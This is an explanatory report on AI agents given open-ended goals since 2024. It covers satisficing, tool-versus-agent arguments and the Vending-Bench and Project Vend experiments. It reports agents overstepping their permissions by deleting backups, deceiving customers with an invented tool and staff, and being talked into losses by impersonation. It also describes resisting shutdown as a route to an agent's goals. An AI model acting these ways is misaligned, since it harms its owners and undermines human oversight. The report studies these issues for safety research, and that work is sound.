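# The trend toward giving AI agents open-ended goals since 2024

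## What an open-ended goal is and what limited ambition means

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by repeatedly using tools, such as a web browser, an email account, a code editor or a means of payment. The agent's deployer is the person or organisation that sets the goal and provides the tools and money. Early agents mostly got single tasks, such as booking a flight or fixing a bug. Since 2024, some deployers have told an agent to run a shop, build up a social media account or pursue a line of research, and left it to work out what that involves.

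An open-ended goal has no built-in end point, so the agent has to choose its own subgoals. A bounded goal states either an end point or a level that counts as enough. People easily confuse the two because open-ended assignments also tend to be long, expensive and loosely supervised, and bounded ones can be too.

### Four instructions for a snack shop

Take a small snack shop whose owner hands some of the work to an agent. The owner might give it any of these instructions:

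- Reorder crisps when fewer than ten packets remain.
- Keep the shelves full within $50 a week.
- Earn $500 this month and then stop.
- Make as much money as possible.

Five things change as you go down the list, and they don't all change at the same step.

| Instruction | End point | Ceiling | Planning decisions | Time horizon | Money and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder crisps | The order goes through | Ten packets or more | Owner | Minutes per order | Price of one order |
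| Keep shelves full | None | Full shelves | Mostly owner; agent picks products | Indefinite | $50 a week |
| Earn $500, then stop | $500 in profit | $500 | Agent | A month at most | Not stated |
| Make as much as possible | None | None | Agent | Indefinite | Not stated |

The end point is the result that completes the work. The stopping condition is the test the agent uses to determine whether it has reached that point. For the $500 target, this might mean checking the shop's accounts. A deadline belongs with the time horizon because it ends the work at a set time, regardless of what the agent has achieved.

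A goal's ceiling is the level of success beyond which doing better adds nothing of value. Keeping a shop's shelves stocked has a ceiling, because a shelf can't be more than full, but the job never ends, because customers keep emptying the shelves. An agent told to sell the shop's old freezer for as much as possible has no ceiling on the price, but its job ends when the freezer is sold.

An open-ended goal also leaves more of the planning to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separates planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it). In about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, people typically made most of the planning decisions and left most of the execution decisions to the model. Planning includes deciding what counts as done. The agent with the crisps rule makes almost no planning decisions,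 whereas an agent told to make money has to decide whether the shop should sell coffee, open on Sundays or stop selling crisps. Some research agents go further and set their own tasks. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out that even these agents stay within their system prompt, the standing text a developer gives the model, though that prompt can be as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

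Time horizon means how long a task lasts, measured either by the agent's running time or by the time a skilled person would need. These can be very different, so a figure is nearly useless unless it is clear which one is meant. Researchers also apply the term to AI systems. *Math for AI safety* (2026), for example, defines a system's time horizon as the highest task difficulty at which it succeeds about half the time. A system can improve greatly on that measure while its users still give it only bounded goals.

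How long a task takes doesn't determine whether it is open-ended. Moving a large codebase to a new programming language might take an agent weeks, but the job is finished once the new version passes the old version's tests. "Maximise clicks on this advert in the next hour" takes only an hour, but has no upper limit. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms for this distinction from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. Episodic tasks end when the agent meets the goal, however long that takes, while continuing tasks have no terminal state and are scored on whatever the agent accumulates. The paper's own test is a simulated online shop in which the agent tries to have as much money as possible after 365 days, so there is a deadline but no point at which the goal is met and no upper limit on the score.

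What the agent controls (budget, logins, authority to sign things) is also separate from how open-ended its goal is. An owner could tell an agent to "make as much money as possible" and give it $20 and no bank login. The same owner could give an agent following the crisps rule access to the shop's entire current account. That goal would be as bounded as before, but a mistake would cost far more.

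All five features describe the assignment, not the agent's abilities. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel grade agents by the complexity of the goals they can handle and, separately, by generality, the range of roles and tasks they can do well. An agent that scores highest on both can still be given a modest job, such as reordering crisps.

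### The satisficer and the maximiser

The idea of aiming for enough comes from economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon described a house seller who considers any offer above $15,000 satisfactory and any offer below it unsatisfactory. Simon addressed the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. He answered in part that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Stopping at the first satisfactory option also takes far less calculation than looking for the best one. In two chess positions that Simon tried, it cut about 10²⁴ possible sequences of sixteen moves to fewer than 100 lines of play.

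*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a satisficer as an agent that aims for a range of acceptable outcomes and changes what it does next once it reaches that range. The paper rejects the view, held by many readers, that satisficing is a low-effort approximation to finding the best outcome. They may hold this view because Simon wanted a realistic account of how people and firms choose with limited time and knowledge.

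Both rules are short. Write S(p) for the score of a plan p, and t for the threshold:

- **Satisficer:** accept any plan p with S(p) ≥ t.
- **Maximiser:** choose the plan p with the highest S(p).

Suppose the shop's agent has thought of these plans for the month. (The numbers are invented. Expected profit is the average over many such months.)

| Plan | Possible results | Expected profit | Chance of at least $500 |
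|---|---|---|---|
| Restock the best sellers | 98%: $550; 2%: $50 | $540 | 98% |
| Deliver to nearby offices | 80%: $900; 20%: $100 | $740 | 80% |
| Borrow money and open a second kiosk | 40%: $3,000; 60%: a $500 loss | $900 | 40% |

Suppose the score is expected profit and the threshold t is $500. The maximiser borrows the money and opens the kiosk. The satisficer accepts any of the three plans, including the kiosk. Its rule does not choose among them, so it takes the first one it finds or uses a tie-breaker. The satisficer's ambition depends on its threshold. If the owner raises t to $800, only the kiosk passes, and both agents choose it. At $1,000, the satisficer has no acceptable plan.

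The score could instead be the chance of earning at least $500, which is probably closer to what an owner with a $500 target has in mind. With t set at 95%, only restocking passes. A maximiser with this score also starts by restocking, but it then keeps adding precautions because the chance never quite reaches 100%. A standby supplier might lift the chance from 98% to 99%, and a spare card reader might lift it to 99.5%.

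*Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), uses the enchanted broomstick from Disney's *Sorcerer's Apprentice* to show how an agent with a limited goal can still go too far. The broomstick has orders to fill a cauldron by 1pm. It scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise, so the goal has a maximum score, a deadline and a definite place. But the broomstick maximises its expected score, and its eyes or memory might be faulty, so each extra bucket makes success slightly more probable, and it floods the workshop. A satisficing broomstick, which accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, can stop once the cauldron is full. Capping the score is therefore not enough, and the rule for choosing plans must be limited too. As the entry acknowledges, however, flooding the workshop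 also has an expected score above 0.95, so the satisficing rule still permits it.

Stuart Armstrong found another gap in a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A maximiser's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's, so becoming a maximiser is an easy way for a satisficer that can rewrite itself to reach its threshold. In a commenter's example, a game-show contestant named Sally is content with an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expectation before the toss is 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10, which would raise her expectation to the 9 she needs.

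Other commenters objected that a satisficer already at its threshold has no reason to change anything. That seems right, and it limits the problem to thresholds that are hard to meet. Another reply was that Sally could choose her whole strategy in advance and plan to refuse the 9, without any rewriting. But a satisficer that plans this way acts like a maximiser whenever only the best strategy meets its threshold, as is the case for the shop's agent at $800.

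So "limited ambition" has to mean more than satisficing. A limited-ambition agent stops when the result is good enough, and it also keeps its resources and influence small, whatever its instructions. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes a system that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints just that one and stops. In the snack shop, such an agent might restock and perhaps try the deliveries, but it would not take out the loan, even if told to make as much money as possible.

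### What the deployer asks for and what the agent tends to do

An instruction is what the deployer asks for, while a disposition is the pattern in what the agent does over many runs. Describing a disposition does not require a view on whether software has desires. *Math for AI safety* invokes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which people ascribe goals to a system because doing so helps them describe and predict its behaviour.

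Models with different dispositions can respond very differently to the same instruction. In Fan and colleagues' simulated shop, every model was told to end the year as rich as possible. Claude Opus 4.7 took 432 turns to complete the year and ranked in the middle on profit, while Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628 turns. Turn counts are a crude measure of ambition because some models do much more per turn than others, but the instructions were identical, so they can't explain a sixfold gap.

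Agents also overreach on small jobs. In one scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were rubbish. A cautious agent deletes those two and asks about the rest. Three of the four products they compared also destroyed a backup that held the only copy of the login details for a live system. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, three products with permissive settings took unauthorised actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before it continues. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product it ran in, so an agent's tendency to overreach depends on the whole product and not just the model. On paired scenarios, Claude Code overreached in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't specify what it was allowed to touch, and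 in none when the prompt did.

A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overreach on 19.51% of harmless tasks. Both benchmarks include only scenarios that can separate careful agents from careless ones, so these rates don't measure how often agents overreach in everyday work. This overreach also isn't quite ambition, because an agent that deletes one file too many has misjudged its permissions and gained nothing.

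*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could hold quantities near a target for 100 steps, with ten runs per model on each task. Both models largely succeeded with one quantity. With two, they often behaved sensibly for a while and then drove one of the quantities far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini ended almost 11,000 above a target of 100, although the penalty grew with the excess. Both models are now old, and the paper gives no overall failure rates. It also suggests that the models may have been copying their own recent moves, in which case "ambition" would be the wrong word. Still, their behaviour became unbounded despite an explicit target and clear feedback.

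### Why safety researchers want limited ambition

Having more resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an agent managing a supply chain, which might line up backup suppliers, hold on to its own computing power and resist shutdown at busy times, all to move goods efficiently. An agent that only has to reach a set target has less reason to do any of this. If restocking is enough to meet the target, for example, taking out a loan adds nothing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the human power to override an AI system as a hindrance to the system's goals, but acknowledges that an agent that stops pursuing its goal at a threshold may never take it into account.

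Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* makes a related case for giving even very capable systems a series of limited orders, because the system can check with its user before and during each job and needs only as much power as the job requires. A critic replied in the comments that such a system needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition between AI companies and between countries selects for more agentic and autonomous systems. If deployers increasingly want open-ended work done, they may replace agents that stop once a result is good enough with ones that keep working.

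## Predictions and first attempts, up to the end of 2024

Well before language models could act as agents, people were arguing about whether competition favours more independent AI systems. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore. Karnofsky called such a system a tool. A tool shows its user the highest-scoring action, whereas an agent finds that action and carries it out.

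### The case that agents will beat tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen predicted that users would choose agents over tools "unless they're considerably worse". The economic half of his argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a person's checks take up a share h of the total time and the machine's share becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s) times faster, which can never exceed 1/h. For example, if human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double its speed.

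Suppose the snack shop's agent takes ten minutes to prepare an order and the owner takes ten minutes to check it. An agent ten times faster cuts the total from twenty minutes to eleven, ten of which are the owner's checking. So the better the agent gets, the more the owner gains by no longer checking. Gwern adds that the checks also become less useful, because people who rely on a system get worse at correcting it. In "advanced chess", where players consult a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games.

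The other half of the argument is that a system that can act can also choose what to learn from. An image classifier with 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will improve faster if it can choose to train on more photos of cats. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves, but it went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always limit itself to giving advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help.

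*Tools want to become agents*, a post modelled on Armstrong's argument about satisficers, considers a tool asked for the best plan its owner can carry out with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may well be to put the tool in charge.

Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow this down. A bigger limitation for this report is that the prediction covers agents with any kind of goal. It would come true even if the world filled with agents that only reorder crisps without asking. The argument applies to open-ended goals only by extension. If an owner's approval of each order is a bottleneck, so is the owner's choice of what the agent should do next.

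### The case for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, predicted that advanced AI would come as a growing collection of services. He argued that customers pay for results, such as a translated page or a spacecraft design, and that nearly all such tasks have a limited scope and must finish without undue cost or delay. In his account, competing developers therefore tune each system to its task, which tends to remove wasteful activity such as gathering resources for later. When customers want something new, AI-assisted development supplies another service, so nobody needs one agent that can do everything.

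Drexler's standard example is translation. A translation system might use deep knowledge of history and chemistry, but its goal is only to translate the given text. He treats even "cure cancer" as a bundle of smaller jobs, including experiments, modelling and project management. Different systems would do these jobs under human oversight, which the law often already requires.

Drexler partly agrees that the need for speed favours agents. He expects people to hand over decisions in missile defence and financial trading, where a delay can be fatal or expensive. He argues that strategy is different because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can pick one quickly. Amdahl's law supports his argument. If the snack shop's owner spends twenty minutes each quarter deciding whether to sell coffee, removing the owner from that decision would save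 almost no time, though removing them from hourly pricing decisions could save much more.

So both predictions could come true in a world with many agents. They differ over planning decisions, and how much an owner gains by handing those to an agent depends on how often they arise and how much the owner's judgement improves them. They also differ over what people want. Gwern writes that nobody really wants excellent advice on which stock to buy; they want "a money pump spitting cash at us". Drexler argues that even the endless pursuit of better technology breaks down into research tasks that each come to an end. That seems true, but someone still has to choose the next task, and the kind of owner Gwern describes would rather not make that choice.

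Drexler expected curiosity and old ambitions to lead some people to build open-ended agents, and warned that "money-maximizers" would pose "particularly difficult problems". A few experiments with money-making agents therefore don't refute him, though widespread commercial use would.

### Open-ended goals in 2023

Such experiments began almost as soon as a capable enough model was available. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, a brand designer named Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model that it was "HustleGPT", an entrepreneurial AI with $100. The prompt, which Futurism reproduced, gave it only one goal, to "turn that into as much money as possible in the shortest time possible". It was not allowed to do anything illegal, and The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* adds that manual labour was also ruled out. Fall promised daily updates for 30 days.

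The goal had no end point and no upper limit. GPT-4 proposed a website that would earn commission by recommending sustainable products, and wrote prompts for an image generator. It couldn't register the site or spend the money, so Fall did both. In Karnofsky's terms, GPT-4 was still a tool, though one with an open-ended goal. Fall carried out GPT-4's plans, which is the reverse of the division of labour that Anthropic later found in Claude Code.

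Fall's following on Twitter grew from under 4,000 to more than 96,000 within weeks, according to Fortune (2023). A backlash followed, and Market Realist later wrote that the business didn't seem to have produced the expected results. Even a large profit would have been weak evidence of GPT-4's business ability, since an audience that size would bring visitors to almost any website.

AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two free programs from the same spring, tried to take the person out of the middle. Both put a language model in a loop, which in BabyAGI went roughly like this:

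1. The user types in an objective and a first task.
2. The model carries out the task at the top of the list.
3. The program stores the result.
4. The model adds new tasks in light of that result and the objective.
5. The model puts the list in a new order, and the program returns to step 2.

The original BabyAGI had no test for whether it had met the objective, so it ran until the user stopped it. In AutoGPT, the model picked one command at a time, such as a web search, and by default the user had to approve each one. The sample role on its set-up screen was an AI that would run businesses to increase the user's net worth.

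The loop kept the model working, but the model was often wrong. Users found that AutoGPT repeated searches, lost track of earlier results and kept making plans instead of finishing anything. Re-planning could make matters worse, because if the model wrongly recorded that it had saved a file, every later plan started from that mistake.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was more optimistic. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), he proposed giving an AI system $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The system would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts. He thought this might be as little as two years away, but that AI still lacked a reliable memory and the ability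 to plan at several levels at once, so that many subgoals serve one end. He also wanted a public conversation, and probably a pause, before anyone put such a system to real use.

This goal is technically bounded, because $1 million is enough, but a tenfold return in a few months is so hard to get that the bound hardly matters, as with the snack shop's $800 threshold. A single success could also be luck. In January 2026, two and a half years after the proposal, Suleyman was running Microsoft's AI division and still described the test as the next big milestone to watch for (Agarwal, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, 2026).

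### Why errors mattered more over long jobs

In December 2023 OpenAI published its own account of what makes a system an agent. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree: how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They divide it into four parts:

- **Goal complexity:** how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve.
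- **Environmental complexity:** how varied the settings are in which it can succeed, including how many tools and people it must deal with and for how long.
- **Adaptability:** how well it copes with the unexpected.
- **Independent execution:** how reliably it achieves its goals with little human help.

As with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades, a high score for goal complexity doesn't make a goal open-ended. The paper's main example of an agent's task, helping someone bake a good chocolate cake tonight, is bounded. The paper mostly considers systems that pursue goals set by people, and it describes GPT-4 as able to complete only a limited range of real-world tasks.

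They also explain why long jobs were so difficult. An agent may need to get a long sequence of actions right, so even rare errors add up. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

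The calculation overstates the risk of failure for an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes, and it assumes that errors are independent. But it shows why a model that impressed people in a short conversation could fail at running a business. A deployer can keep a bounded job short enough that the agent will probably make no serious mistake. An open-ended job, however, has no last step, so unless the error rate falls to zero, the agent will eventually make a mistake and has to be able to recover.

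The remedies that Shavit and colleagues suggest mostly make jobs smaller or interrupt them. One early developer split a troubleshooting agent's work into gathering information, calculating and reasoning, and tested each part separately, much as Drexler would have advised. A deployer could also make an agent "time out" until a person authorises it to continue, giving even an open-ended job regular stopping points. Shavit and colleagues nevertheless expected competition to discourage such limits. A software company that believes its rival is using unsupervised coding agents may feel forced to do the same, even if the code sometimes has serious security flaws.

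### What deployers asked of agents in 2024

Most AI agents on sale in 2024 were meant for tasks that had a clear end point. Customer-service bots handled one enquiry at a time and passed difficult ones to staff. Devin, a coding agent that the start-up Cognition announced in March, took on tasks such as fixing a reported bug. In October Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", which let its Claude model operate a desktop by looking at screenshots, moving the pointer and typing. A typical task was copying details from a spreadsheet into a web form.

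*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 67 agents available or announced by 31 December 2024. About half had come out in the second half of that year. Fifty of the 67 specialised in software engineering or computer use. The index left out most customer-service bots because they had little more independence than an ordinary chatbot. It classed AutoGPT as a framework for building agents rather than an agent.

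It also left out systems that could not "open-endedly" do a diverse range of tasks, such as bots that only propose fixes to code. "Open-endedly" here refers only to the range of jobs a user can assign. Casper and colleagues recorded 33 kinds of information about each system, including its developer's intended use for it, but nothing about when a job counts as finished. The index is therefore good evidence that agents were multiplying, but only indirect evidence about their goals. If a user had told a coding agent to build a profitable business, the index would not show it. Some people were experimenting with such goals, using systems like the AI Scientist (Sakana AI's automated researcher) and Truth Terminal (a model with its own social media account).

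*AI Agent Governance*, a field guide, collects several test results from the period. On one set of tasks, agents matched people on work that takes a person about half an hour, but completed fewer than 20% of the tasks that take an hour or more. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, the agents' success rate fell from 20.8% to 4.8% and then to zero as the problems got harder.

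RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on AI research problems under different time limits. With two hours, the agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents started fast but made poor use of the extra time, which is a serious handicap in a job like running a shop. In 2025, Vending-Bench tested agents on a simulated version of that job.

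## From a simulated vending machine to a real office shop, 2025

Andon Labs, a start-up founded by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, began by testing AI models for dangerous abilities. One was the ability to gather resources over a long period, which many scenarios of serious harm from AI depend on. In *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Backlund said the founders had considered giving a model an online business to run. They chose a vending machine because people walk past even a badly run one, whereas a new website might get no visitors.

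### The first Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put nine models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day for the machine's spot. It looked up wholesalers, ordered stock by email, set prices and sent a second agent to fill the machine. Another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and each day's sales were calculated with a formula based on prices, the range of products, the weather and the day of the week. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, with unsold stock counted at cost.

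The agent made all the planning decisions within this small business, and its score had no upper limit. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay its fee for ten days in a row. No level of earnings ended a run, and the agents didn't know about the message limit.

| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
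| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was more than twice the human's, but it made money in only three of its five runs. Four of the nine models finished, on average, with less than they started with. The human baseline is limited because it comes from one person, who had no experience of the task and played for five hours.

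Most failures began with a small mistake about a delivery. The agent sent its helper to stock the machine on the morning of the expected date in a wholesaler's email, but the goods arrived later that day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but many agents concluded that something had gone badly wrong, and few recovered. Claude 3.5 Haiku spent weeks threatening a supplier who had in fact delivered, and ended by demanding more than $30,000 within one second. A full memory doesn't explain these failures, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up.

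In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent made the usual mistake about a delivery. It also misremembered the rules, thinking that ten days without sales, rather than ten days of unpaid fees, would end the business, so it announced that it was closing. When the $2 fee was still being charged, the agent wrote to the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime", which by its own count had cost it $24. None of the emails was sent, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*.

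The agent had, in effect, made up a stopping condition for a job that had none. The simulation offered no way to close the business and keep the remaining money, and whenever the agent replied without using a tool, it automatically received a message to continue its mission. Closing was a mistake in this case, because the agent still had $476 and its stock was on the way. But a real owner would sometimes want an agent to close a failing business, and this test could not reward that decision.

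The agents were not relentless, even though their score had no upper limit. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, the model sold no more than before and often just waited for the next day.

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, did much better. It skipped ahead to the next day more often than other models, so its 2,000 messages covered up to three times as many days. Backlund told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the model had turned the goal of making a profit into making as much as possible in the shortest time. But its host, Nathan Labenz, estimated that Grok had earned about four times as much as the human over perhaps five times as many days, which would mean it earned slightly less per day. Petersson agreed that profit per day might be the more interesting measure. Vending-Bench 2, a successor to the benchmark, followed in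 November.

xAI presented the result at Grok 4's launch. Musk joked that the company just needed a million vending machines to make $4.7 billion a year, R&D World reported. Backlund and Petersson had warned in their paper that developers might train models to do well on such tests, and so strengthen the ability that the tests exist to monitor.

### Project Vend, phase one

In March 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic tried the same job with real customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge in the company's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius.

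The system prompt told Claudius that it owned the machine and that its task was to "generate profits from it". The published part of the prompt gives no sum or date at which to stop, but it does include some limits. Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, and it was not to order much more than the shop could hold, about 10 of each product in the machine and 30 in storage. A bankruptcy rule like this gives the agent a reason to avoid losing everything, but no reason to stop earning.

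Claudius chose the products, suppliers and prices, and was allowed to sell more than ordinary snacks. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real emails.

Claudius was good at finding unusual products. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. Then an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted one too. Claudius bought many metal cubes and quoted prices without checking what they had cost, so it sold many at a loss. It also gave away a cube and a bag of crisps, and let customers talk it into many discounts. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers.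 Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Claudius also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

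Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net worth from 13 March to 17 April, but no accounts. The Decoder describes a fall after the purchase of the metal cubes, a brief recovery and then a sharp drop. Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* puts the starting balance at $1,000 and the final one at under $800. The New Yorker reported that a tungsten sale wiped out 17% of the shop's net worth in one day, according to a summary in Futurism's *Bot Business Owner*.

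Claudius was given an open-ended instruction to make money, but it did not pursue profit in an open-ended way. An agent maximising profit would have bought the Irn-Bru, and even one aiming for a modest profit would have stopped selling cubes below cost. Claudius mostly did what the person in the chat wanted, which Anthropic suspects was a result of its training as a helpful assistant.

The customers were not typical, however, because Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. In *Project Vend*, a blog post about the experiment, Willison recalls wondering about this when reading how the shop was set up. Claudius might have lost less money in an ordinary office.

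On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried many times to email Anthropic's security team.

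It was 1 April, and Claudius soon wrote in its notes about a meeting that never took place, where security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave this explanation to the real staff and went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or why it ended. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that it had lasted more than 36 hours. An agent with a short, bounded job would probably have finished and started afresh long before then, but Claudius carried the mistake from one conversation into the next.

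### Seven machines and no meaningful profit

By late August, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms and tried six models. Its *Safety Report* (2025) records more than 500 users and more than $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly intervened.

As at Anthropic, the agents made the business decisions and were supposed to make a profit, while people did the physical work and approved the final purchases. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a happy hour during which everything cost $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It then offered a customer $50,000 in store credit for $1,000, and let him use some of the credit to pay the $1,000. After someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent estimated that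 the goods would cost it about $493,000, against revenue of $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

A customer had earlier persuaded this agent to score people on "trust" and "business" in every message. Andon Labs observed that the agent seemed far more focused on those scores than on profit. An agent that has to choose its own subgoals can also pick up bad ones from the people it deals with. Reminding the agents about profit helped, at least for a while.

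The agents were also poor at budgeting. Petersson described one that tried to buy five items at about $500 each with only around $1,600. It bought three and had roughly $100 left. Its bank balance limited its spending, but the agent showed no sign of holding money back for later.

The human check on purchases prevented some of the worst losses. Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and convinced an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a person had to approve it. Human reviewers also stopped an agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a request to license new language-processing algorithms, after a customer claimed to have $1 million to spend on them.

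Backlund and Petersson nevertheless expect such checks to disappear. They argue, much as Gwern did, that people will become a bottleneck once agents work a thousand times faster. In 2025 their agents were still so easy to fool that removing the checks would have cost more than it saved.

The safety report also examined whether the agents sought power. They often tried to enter new markets and win more customers, but Andon Labs considered this normal for a growing business. It saw no agent refuse maintenance or shutdown, or collect sensitive information about customers. A "CEO" agent that supervised two others sometimes wrote about its "empire". When Andon Labs was slow to handle some refunds, the agent wrote page after page about a nuclear payment apocalypse, but it took no actions to match this language. The language may have come partly from its instructions, since Backlund said in the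 interview that the company had prompted a CEO agent to build a "vending empire".

Some agents deceived people. GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, described it in detail, and stood by the claim when an employee challenged it. Another model invented four members of a pricing team. Andon Labs found that nearly all such cases were attempts to please a customer, so they are not evidence of ambition.

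### Project Vend, phase two

Anthropic published its second account of the experiment, *Project Vend* (2025), in December. By then Claudius had moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and it had a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. It also had a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could collect payment before placing an order. It still needed a person to pay for every purchase, and people still delivered the goods and filled the shelves.

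Anthropic added two more agents. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other custom goods. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, gave Claudius targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss.

Claudius didn't stop when it reached these targets. In one message, Cash congratulated it on revenue of $408.75, which was 208% of the target, and then turned to a quarterly target of $15,000. The message ended, "Execute with discipline. Build the empire." The targets set a minimum for each period, and the overall goal still had no upper limit.

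The shop did improve. Anthropic's chart of combined profits shows that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the later part of phase two. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit, as did some tungsten cubes after Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them. But Anthropic gives no total profit and concedes that the business still couldn't reliably make money even on its most popular items. In a November CBS News report, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, said that Claudius had "lost quite a bit of money", though he may have meant the whole period since March.

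### Better models or better procedures?

Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the set of agents over the same months, so its results can't show how much each change contributed. A fair test would change one of these at a time, for example by giving the old model the new tools.

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures. In phase one, Claudius tended to answer a request with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, its prompt told it to research both first. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Always showing Claudius what an item had cost also addressed the mistake behind the tungsten losses. Neither change requires a more capable model, although such a model may follow procedures more reliably.

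The happy hour also suggests that a newer model was not enough. The agent that agreed to sell a Cybertruck for $1 ran on Sonnet 4, one of the phase two models.

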